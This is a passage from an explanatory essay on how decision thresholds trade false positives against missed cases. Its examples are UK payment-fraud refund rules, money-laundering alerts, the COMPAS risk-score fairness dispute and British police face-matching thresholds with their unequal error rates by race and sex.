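The bank's threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If the bank pays only a share s of a stolen payment, it saves money by flagging when p is at least C/(s × A). With a £5 check and a £1,000 payment, a bank that bears the whole loss should flag at 0.5%, and one that bears half should flag at 1%. A bank that bears none has no financial reason to check. A threshold that counted everyone's losses, including £50 of harm to a wrongly flagged customer, would be 5.2%. A change in liability rules can therefore move a bank from checking too little to checking too much, even if its model stays the same.

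Britain recently changed those rules for authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Banks already had to refund most payments that customers had not authorised, but refunds for these scams depended largely on a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

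Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most fraud victims who paid through Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who took too little care. Making the receiving firm pay half was the largest change, because it gave every firm a reason to look for "mules", the accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money.

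The rule has raised refunds. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that the refunded share of all APP scam losses rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) reports 88% for the first 18 months, but counts only losses that qualified for a refund. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

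The effect on fraud is less certain. Frontier Economics estimated that scam losses in the rule's first year were about 21% below their 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates, which had the most room to improve. That fits the theory, but firms with an unusually bad year also tend to improve the next year even without a new rule. Losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, and some criminals may have switched to them.

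More recent figures look worse. Losses from authorised push payment fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), citing the trade body UK Finance. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2%, to £343.5 million. The PSR points out that UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, whereas the evaluation counted it when the victim paid, so some of the rise may come from old investment scams whose victims took months to notice. But the new figures extend past the period the evaluation studied, so the early improvement may not have lasted.

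### Delayed payments and closed accounts

Firms responded much as the threshold formula predicts. The new rule had raised the cost of a missed scam most for firms that had not belonged to the voluntary code. Six of the 12 such firms in the evaluation's sample introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 members. These counts are rough because the evaluators compiled them from firms' own descriptions. One non-member told Frontier Economics it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". A separate law, in force since 30 October 2024, gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments.

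Nobody knows how many of those payments were honest, because the firms gave the evaluators no comparable figures on holds, false positives or delays to legitimate payments. One firm said it held more payments after the rule came in, but fewer genuine ones now set off its checks. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. Some customers were glad of the intervention once they understood it.

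Without data on false positives, the evaluation can't establish that the rule did more good than harm overall. It found a net benefit of £17–29 million by subtracting £44–56 million a year in extra costs for firms from the £73 million fall in fraud, but it didn't count the harm of delays to honest customers. At £50 each, between 340,000 and 580,000 wrongly held payments a year would cancel the benefit. That is roughly one in every 10,000 of the more than five billion payments that Faster Payments carries each year. However, a short delay may do much less than £50 of harm, and the calculation also leaves out some benefits, including the distress spared by an estimated 34,800 fewer scams a year.

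Firms told Frontier Economics that they concentrated extra checks on cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers, suspected mules and customers likely to fall for a scam. One described the last group as elderly people with large balances who were not very good with technology. These customers may be at greater risk, but their honest payments are also more likely to be stopped. Firms also worried about delaying business customers' payments, since this could hold up wages or a property sale. For payments that customers start from a shop's website or another company's app, one provider reported that the share of customers completing them fell by about ten percentage points after one bank began asking first-time payers to use a card reader. None of this shows which customers are wrongly blocked most often for a given level of risk.

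Freezing or closing an account can do more harm than stopping a payment. A consumer organisation told the evaluators that account freezes and delays were especially hard for a woman with very limited mobility who depended on online banking. Firms reported freezing whole accounts that had received suspicious money, sometimes when they thought the holder was an unwitting mule.

Banks can have a strong incentive to close accounts because an ordinary current account earns little. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest customer brings in £60 of future profit and a mule would cost the receiving bank £2,500 in refunds. The bank does best by closing any account with more than a 60/2,560, or 2.3%, chance of being a mule. Among customers right at that threshold, about 98 in 100 are innocent. If losing an account also does £500 of harm to an honest customer, the threshold should be 18%.

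Frontier Economics judged the risk of such "debanking" to be limited, largely because several larger firms said they expected little effect on access to accounts. The evaluation gives no count of closures, and the larger firms' statements are weak evidence about the smaller firms, many of which had to change their practices more.

### Money-laundering alerts

The imbalance is even greater when banks look for money laundering. Software flags unusual transactions, staff review the alerts, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to the authorities. The bank often loses no money to the crime, so the penalty for missing it comes almost entirely from the law. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay more than $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. In Britain, a bank employee who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison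 for up to five years.

A needless report takes little more than staff time, and the law generally protects banks that report in good faith. If a report costs £50 and the bank expects a missed case to cost an average of £20,000 in penalties, it should report any case with at least a 1 in 400 chance of being criminal. Banks generally may not tell customers about a report, so an innocent person has no opportunity to explain.

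Figures on what happens to the alerts are old and incomplete. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade association, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. At those rates, about one alert in 600 would have drawn an inquiry. The alerts are probably more useful than that, because the association's members wanted lighter rules and police can search the reports later without contacting the bank. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further. Neither figure measures precision, because an inquiry does not prove guilt and a report that nobody follows up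 may still be correct.

Sending the authorities too many reports can also help criminals. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that when fines for missed cases are too high, banks report transactions they do not really find suspicious, and investigators cannot pick out the ones that matter. If a bank reported every transaction, its reports would give investigators no information about which ones were suspicious. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would work like h in the threshold formula, by making the bank pay for some of the harm its false positives do to others.

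## Why does one threshold give different groups different error rates?

An agency that holds everyone to the same threshold can still wrongly flag people in one group far more often than in another. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts consult when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate. The two sides used different error measures, and no imperfect tool can equalize all of these measures across groups with different base rates.

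### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's test of these scores. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

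ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a flag because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores. A false positive was therefore someone with a medium or high score whom police did not re-arrest. ProPublica computed error rates for 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
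| Flagged and re-arrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but re-arrested | 532 | 461 |
| Neither flagged nor re-arrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica emphasized COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have had a medium or high score. Among those who reoffended, white people were much more likely than Black people to have had a low score. The false positive rate for COMPAS's separate violent crime score was also about twice as high for Black defendants (38%) as for white defendants (18%).

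ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar records and the same later behaviour. This finding is less certain, because researchers who tried to reconstruct Northpointe's secret formula concluded that the score need not depend on race once they had modelled the effect of age more flexibly.

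Northpointe pointed to precision, which was slightly higher for Black defendants. Individual scores also corresponded to similar re-arrest rates for both races. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that police re-arrested 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the Black defendants who had scored 7. Northpointe's figures help a judge estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's figures matter more to a defendant who will not reoffend, because they give the chance of being flagged anyway.

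Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica mistakenly kept people it could not follow for a full two years if they had already reoffended, while leaving out the rest. This raised the overall re-arrest rate from about 36% to 45%, so the base rates and precision in the table are too high. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

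### How both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disputed figures are tied together by a formula. Take a group with base rate b. The people a classifier correctly flags make up b × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − precision)/precision others. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, and dividing by the innocent share, 1 − b, gives

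false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

This holds for every classifier that flags at least one guilty person. Suppose precision and the hit rate are both 60% in two groups of 1,000 people. If half of the first group will offend, the classifier catches 300 of the 500 offenders and flags 200 of the 500 innocent people, a false positive rate of 40%. If 30% of the second group will offend, it catches 180 of the 300 offenders and flags 120 of the 700 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 17%. If officials require these groups to have equal precision and equal hit rates, the false positive rates must differ.

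In ProPublica's data, the odds of reoffending, b/(1 − b), are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The hit rate is 1.38 times as high, and slightly better precision for Black defendants contributes a factor of 0.85. Multiplied together, these give 1.91, the ratio of the Black false positive rate to the white one. If precision and the false positive rate for Black defendants both matched the white levels, the classifier would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

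The gap in false positive rates matters most when a flag leads to punishment. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants get longer sentences, the average sentences of people in the two groups who do not reoffend differ by the extra time multiplied by that gap. If each flag added a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would get about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. If a flag led to job training instead, the same gap would mean that these Black defendants benefited more.

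Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Except in two special cases, no method can meet three conditions at once: scores are calibrated within each group, innocent people have the same average score in both groups, and guilty people have the same average score in both groups.

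The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of guilty people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect, with x at 0 and y at 1. If base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but those scores would be useless for choosing whom to flag. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies equally to software and to judges who estimate risk without it.

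### The case for a single threshold

Since some measure has to differ between groups, officials need a reason to choose which ones to equalize. Corbett-Davies and colleagues started from the total harm that errors cause. If errors are equally harmful for everyone and the risk estimates are accurate, the threshold formula gives every defendant the same cut-off, 1/(1 + r). Any other rule that detains the same number of people jails somebody who is less dangerous than somebody it releases. Swapping those two would prevent more crime without jailing more people. With a threshold of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white ones, a court would release a Black defendant with a 15% risk and jail a white defendant with the same risk.

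"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" describes a new model of violent reoffending, trained on the Broward data without using race. A single threshold set to detain 30% of defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. The false positive rates were 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants, a gap much like the one ProPublica had found.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates between groups are poor evidence of discrimination. Whether a court holds everyone to one standard depends on how it treats people near the threshold, but a false positive rate also depends on how many people are far above or below the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

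In one example, police start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the court releases them all. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the denominator now includes more innocent people, but nobody is better off, and many people have been arrested who would previously have been left alone.

Two groups with the same base rate can have different error rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk, while half of another group has a 5% risk and half has a 35% risk, so both base rates are 20%. At a threshold of 25%, an agency flags nobody in the first group and half of the second, including 41% of the second group's innocent members.

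### How the cost ratio changes the gap

The cost ratio strongly affects the size of the gap in false positives between groups, though it does not create a difference in risk between them. An invented example has two groups of 1,000 people each and a model whose risk estimates are correct for both.

| Risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 700 |
| 20% | 400 | 250 |
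| 60% | 200 | 50 |

The base rate is 22% in group A and 11.5% in group B. At r = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the agency flags only people with a 60% risk. At r = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, so the agency also flags those with a 20% risk.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at r = 1 | 80 / 780 = 10.3% | 20 / 885 = 2.3% | 8 points | 4.5 |
| False positive rate at r = 10 | 400 / 780 = 51.3% | 220 / 885 = 24.9% | 26 points | 2.1 |
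| False negative rate at r = 1 | 100 / 220 = 45% | 85 / 115 = 74% | −28 points | 0.6 |
| False negative rate at r = 10 | 20 / 220 = 9% | 35 / 115 = 30% | −21 points | 0.3 |

Raising r from 1 to 10 more than triples the difference between the two groups' false positive rates but halves the ratio between them. It adds 320 wrongly flagged people in group A and 200 in group B, even if nobody thought about groups when choosing r. The gap disappears at extreme values of r. At r = 20 the threshold falls below 5%, so the agency flags everybody and both false positive rates are 100%. At r = 1/10 it flags nobody and both rates are zero.

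The Broward data follow the same pattern. When ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags, the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, a difference of about 21 points and a ratio of 1.9. When it counted only high scores, the rates fell to 16% and 5%. The difference halved, but the ratio rose to about three. A campaigner or vendor can therefore make the same tool look better or worse by choosing whether to report the difference or the ratio.

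Some critics said ProPublica should have used a higher cut-off. Chouldechova replied that the gap in error rates persists at higher cut-offs, and that a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with published estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. The 2.6 matches the figure for Philadelphia's probation forecasts, which was a ratio of error counts, not of how serious the errors were. Still, any ratio of seriousness well above 1 implies a lower threshold than the critics wanted.

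### When the model is worse for one group

In the invented example, the model estimates risk equally well for both groups. A real model may be less accurate for one group, perhaps because its training data include few people from that group or because their records are less informative. This lower accuracy is a separate cause of unequal error rates, and better data or a better model can reduce the problem.

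A less accurate model can produce fewer or more false positives, depending on r. Suppose the model has no useful information about group A and gives all 1,000 people the group's average risk, 22%. The scores are still calibrated. At r = 1 the agency now flags nobody in the group, so the false positive rate falls from 10.3% to zero, but the agency misses all 220 offenders. At r = 10 it flags everybody, and the rate rises from 51.3% to 100%. If each wrongly flagged person counts as 1, the total penalty rises in both cases, from 180 to 220 at r = 1 and from 600 to 780 at r = 10.

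Corbett-Davies and Goel ran a similar experiment on the Broward data. Using a threshold of 25%, they gradually made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, which means the court would have passed a test of equal false positive rates by choosing which Black defendants to jail almost at random.

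Designers can also discriminate deliberately by ignoring information. A bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people because their neighbours are poor. An outsider who sees only the scores and outcomes cannot tell whether people in a group really have similar risks or whether the designers left out the records that would have distinguished them. Checking requires access to the model and its inputs.

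Sometimes the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a score of 7 was about as risky as a man with a score of 5. A court that applied one cut-off to the scores would therefore have flagged women at a lower probability of reoffending than men, which a single threshold is supposed to prevent. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

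Face-matching software can also be less accurate for some groups. In tests that the British government published in December 2025, a police system was less accurate for Black and Asian faces.

For race, the evidence from Broward points mainly to differences in measured risk. The AUC of Corbett-Davies and Goel's model was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, and ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. ProPublica also found that high-risk white defendants were 3.6 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk ones, compared with 3.0 times for Black defendants. This suggests that high scores separated Black reoffenders less sharply, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap between men and women came from scores that overstated women's risk.

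### Doubts about the base rates and the costs

Those comparisons treat an arrest as proof of reoffending and no arrest as proof of innocence. But many offenders are never caught, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, white offenders are more likely than Black offenders to be recorded as innocent. A model can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still understate white defendants' risk of committing a crime. A single threshold on its scores would flag Black defendants at a lower actual risk than white defendants.

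Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this objection for minor offences but think it is weaker for violent ones. They cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched victims' reports and offenders' self-reports.

The size of the base-rate difference also depends on the place and the offence. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* covers 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area. After release, police re-arrested 44% of the Black people and 42% of the white people, a much smaller difference than in Broward County. For violent crime, the re-arrest rates were 11% and 7%. Predicting only violent crime there would give more trustworthy labels, but it would also make the relative difference in base rates larger, which by Chouldechova's formula tends to widen the relative gap in false-positive rates.

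Even with perfect records, a single threshold minimizes total harm only if each type of error does the same harm to everyone. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) proposes judging a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority, including its long-term effects. Jailing one more man may do more damage in a neighbourhood where many fathers are already in jail, and a wrongful stop may do more harm to someone police have already stopped ten times. If a false positive did twice as much harm in one group, the ratio of false-negative harm to false-positive harm (r) would fall from 10 to 5 for that group, and its threshold would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%.

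But the harm from a missed crime may also differ by group. Most violent offenders attack people they know, usually of the same race, so a higher threshold for Black defendants would leave more Black victims unprotected. If a missed crime also did twice as much harm in that group, r would return to 10 and the threshold to 9.1%. This argument is much weaker for drug possession or benefit fraud, where the flagged person's neighbours gain little from a correct flag. Nobody has measured these harms by group well enough to say what the thresholds should be, so it is an assumption to treat them as either equal or unequal.

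Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) connects precision to what an official should believe about a flagged person, and the balance between false positives and false negatives to how the state treats each group. In Broward County, there were 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. Hellman regards such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness but not proof. That seems right, since the same cost ratio can produce very different ratios of false positives to false negatives in populations with different risks.

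In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that risk estimates distorted by race cannot justify coercion at all, and that even reliable ones should lead to support for the people flagged instead of restraint wherever possible. Support would make a false positive less harmful for everyone, so the unequal rates would do less harm even if they stayed the same.

Defenders of single thresholds have also come to put more weight on consequences. The rewritten *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) still rejects equal error rates as a design rule, because enforcing them can leave every group worse off. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues now distinguish decisions such as diabetes screening, where people largely agree on what a good outcome is, from decisions such as college admissions, which require balancing competing goals.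 They recommend weighing the effects of each policy directly.

The theorems are settled, so the disagreements that remain in 2026 are about their inputs. Some critics reject the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy, because accuracy depends on the outcome that designers chose to predict. If arrests are a poor measure of crime, a model that predicts arrests slightly less well may predict crime better. Several models can also be equally accurate overall but make different errors, which may let an agency choose one with a smaller gap between groups without losing accuracy. Others would deliberately lower Black defendants' scores, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for them, because they argue that harsh decisions do Black defendants more damage in an unequal society.

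The cost ratio, r, gets less attention. In the invented example, a researcher who judged the model by accuracy would therefore compare groups A and B at r = 1 and report an 8-point gap in false positive rates. An agency that used the same model at r = 10 would produce a 26-point gap.

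## What happened when British police changed their face-matching threshold?

In Broward County, the racial gap in false positives came mainly from differences in measured risk. A gap can also arise when software confuses some groups' faces more often than others'. British police chiefs learned in 2024 that their national face-matching system had this fault. They raised its threshold, which greatly reduced the problem, but reversed the change a month later because forces were getting too few leads.

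### A higher threshold for one month

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photos, which police take when they detain someone. An officer who has a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can search those photos for similar faces. The software lists the most similar ones, leaving out any whose similarity score is below the threshold. An innocent person on the list is a false positive, and a suspect who is on file but not listed is a false negative. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

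The Home Office commissioned that test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, in late 2023. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reconstructs what followed from police documents. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%.

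Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but blamed it for "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The share of searches that produced a list of faces fell from 56% to 14%, a loss of 420 lists per 1,000 searches. Some of those lists would have included the suspect, and others would have contained only innocent people. Neither the council nor the Home Office has published how many were of each kind, so nobody can tell how many useful leads the forces lost or judge whether the reversal was reasonable.

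The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had seen them. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office responded that the software wrongly favoured some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances", that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and that trained people review every result. It had also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office disclosed that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone on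 file. In the laboratory's results, the software achieves that only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photos of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets. The laboratory hid their photos among about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914, the database had no other photo of the volunteer, so anyone the software listed was a false match.

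With no threshold, the right photo came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The threshold matters when the suspect isn't on file, because the most similar face then belongs to someone else.

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person, if on file | Searches that list a wrong person, if suspect not on file | Extra false matches per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
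| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

The last column assumes that police search equally often for people who are on file and people who are not. With 1,000 searches of each kind, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 16 more suspects and produces 25 more false matches, or about 1.6 false matches for each extra suspect. Lowering it one more step finds only five more suspects and produces 104 more false matches.

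These figures are break-even ratios. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 is worthwhile only if a missed suspect is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false match, and lowering it to 0.75 only if it is at least 21 times as bad. If just one suspect in five is on file, the ratios are four times as high, about 6 and 83. Each false match in the table is one search, which can list several innocent people.

### The same score for different faces

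The averages don't show the large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the software listed a wrong person in 0.04% of searches using photos of White volunteers, 5.5% for Black volunteers and 9.9% for Black women.

| Volunteers | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.80 | Correct matches at 0.85 | Correct matches at 0.80 | Extra false matches per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
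| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 0.02 |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 19 |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 6.2 |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

For White faces, lowering the threshold to 0.80 adds about one false match for every 45 extra suspects found, while for Black women it adds about six false matches for every extra suspect. The ratio for White faces would get that bad only if police lowered the threshold further, from 0.80 to 0.75. As with women's COMPAS scores, using a single threshold therefore amounts to accepting weaker evidence against one group, here Black women.

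The test included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% rate is imprecise. The laboratory's margin of error puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%, still far above the 0.1% for White women. At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in false matches were too small to be statistically significant, but with so few volunteers, the test could have missed real differences.

A very high threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found only 83% of the Black men who were on file, compared with 99% of the Asian men.

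A false match harms not the unknown person in the CCTV picture but somebody with a custody photo, who has been arrested before but may never have been convicted. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so whom police search for affects who gets wrongly listed. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the people wrongly listed in first place if police searched equally often for each group, and 9% if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests, so they would be heavily overrepresented even in the second case.

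### Clear photos and a small database

The volunteers' photos were much better than most crime-scene pictures. They showed the whole face in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographer retook any camera-phone picture that came out blurred. CCTV pictures are often dark, blurred or taken from above, which lowers the similarity score even when the software has found the right person. A higher threshold that removes 1.6% of correct matches in the laboratory could remove far more in real investigations. The forces' complaint was therefore plausible, and the laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit their image quality.

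The custody photos also vary in quality. In 2017 the government's biometrics commissioner, Paul Wiles, warned that this risked "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

The laboratory's false match rates look too low because the real database is about 100 times as large as the test version, so it contains many more people who happen to resemble the suspect. If false matches rose in proportion, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20%. This is a rough estimate, since the real database has a different mix of people and a blurred picture may also get lower scores from the wrong faces. Still, neither column of the laboratory's table can be carried over to police work. The Home Office's "over 99%" describes clear photos of people known to be on file.

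Real searches produced very different results. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reported 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%. If the national rate was similar before the threshold went up, at most 20 of the 420 lists lost per 1,000 searches would have helped an investigation, and at least 400 would have led nowhere. Forces would have avoided at least 20 useless lists for each lead they lost. The true ratio could be much lower, because the Scottish figures combine searches of two databases and police may not have recorded every success.

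Even a ratio of 20 to 1 might be acceptable. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a retrospective search identified him. If an operator can dismiss a useless list in a few minutes without affecting anyone else, missing a burglar like him is much worse than producing 20 such lists.

### Why live cameras use a stricter setting

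A false match in live facial recognition can lead an officer to stop an innocent passer-by within seconds. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, told Wilding and Boffey that after a false alert, police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

London's Metropolitan Police uses different software, made by the Japanese company NEC. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for a 2023 report, using the same group of volunteers. With a threshold of 0.60 and 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 of the others. At that setting, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false alerts, and significantly more of them involved Black people.

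The two programs calculate their scores differently, so only their error rates are comparable, not their thresholds. The false positive rate for the national database software at 0.80 was about 160 times as high as for the live system at 0.60. Most of that difference comes from searching 18 times as many faces. The remaining factor of about nine reflects the software and the setting.

The Metropolitan Police now sets its cameras' threshold above 0.60. It recorded ten false alerts from the three million faces it scanned in 2024–25, whereas a rate of one per 6,000 faces would have produced about 500. The higher threshold also makes the cameras miss more wanted people, though nobody can count how many. A strict setting can still produce many arrests. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for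 police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. If 30% of passers-by were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more would occur only about once in 600 times, so chance would be an unlikely explanation even with so few cases. The cause could be the software or the watchlist. A false alert requires a similar face on the watchlist, so a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate on all faces. To separate the two explanations, the force would have to publish the make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds it scans.

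Good results with one product do not carry over to another. Essex Police suspended its own live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### What a false match costs if somebody checks it

The Home Office's main defence of the lower threshold is that a match is only a lead. A trained operator checks the listed faces, and an investigator then reviews any match the operator confirms and looks for other evidence. If this works, a false match wastes some staff time and the innocent person never hears about it.

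The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it can be put into the threshold formula. Let c be the cost of checking a match, q the chance that the check fails to reject a false one, and H the harm of the wrongful accusation that follows. The effective cost of a false match is then

c + q × H

Suppose a check costs £20, a wrongful arrest does £10,000 of harm, and missing a correct match costs £1,000 on average, allowing for the chance that police would have found the suspect anyway. These figures are invented. The next table uses the laboratory's break-even ratios of 1.6, 21 and 65 to show how far police should lower the threshold.

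| False matches that get past the check | Effective cost of a false match | Cost ratio (r) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £30 | 33 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | £120 | 8.3 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 20 | £520 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | £1,020 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The best threshold depends on how reliably reviewers catch false matches, and the reliability needed varies between groups. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 makes sense on average as long as reviewers miss no more than about 6% of false matches. For searches involving Black women, the limit is about 1.4%. Reviewers could therefore be reliable enough to justify the lower threshold on average, but not for searches involving Black women.

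The laboratory did not test the reviewers, and the Home Office has published no figure for q. Research elsewhere is discouraging. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a large passport database, and asked them to find the right person, if present. Participants got more than half of the lists of adults wrong, either by missing the right person or by choosing the wrong one. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so training and selection can help, but even they made many mistakes.

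Most people could tell two random strangers apart, but this task is hard because the software has searched 19 million photos and picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect.

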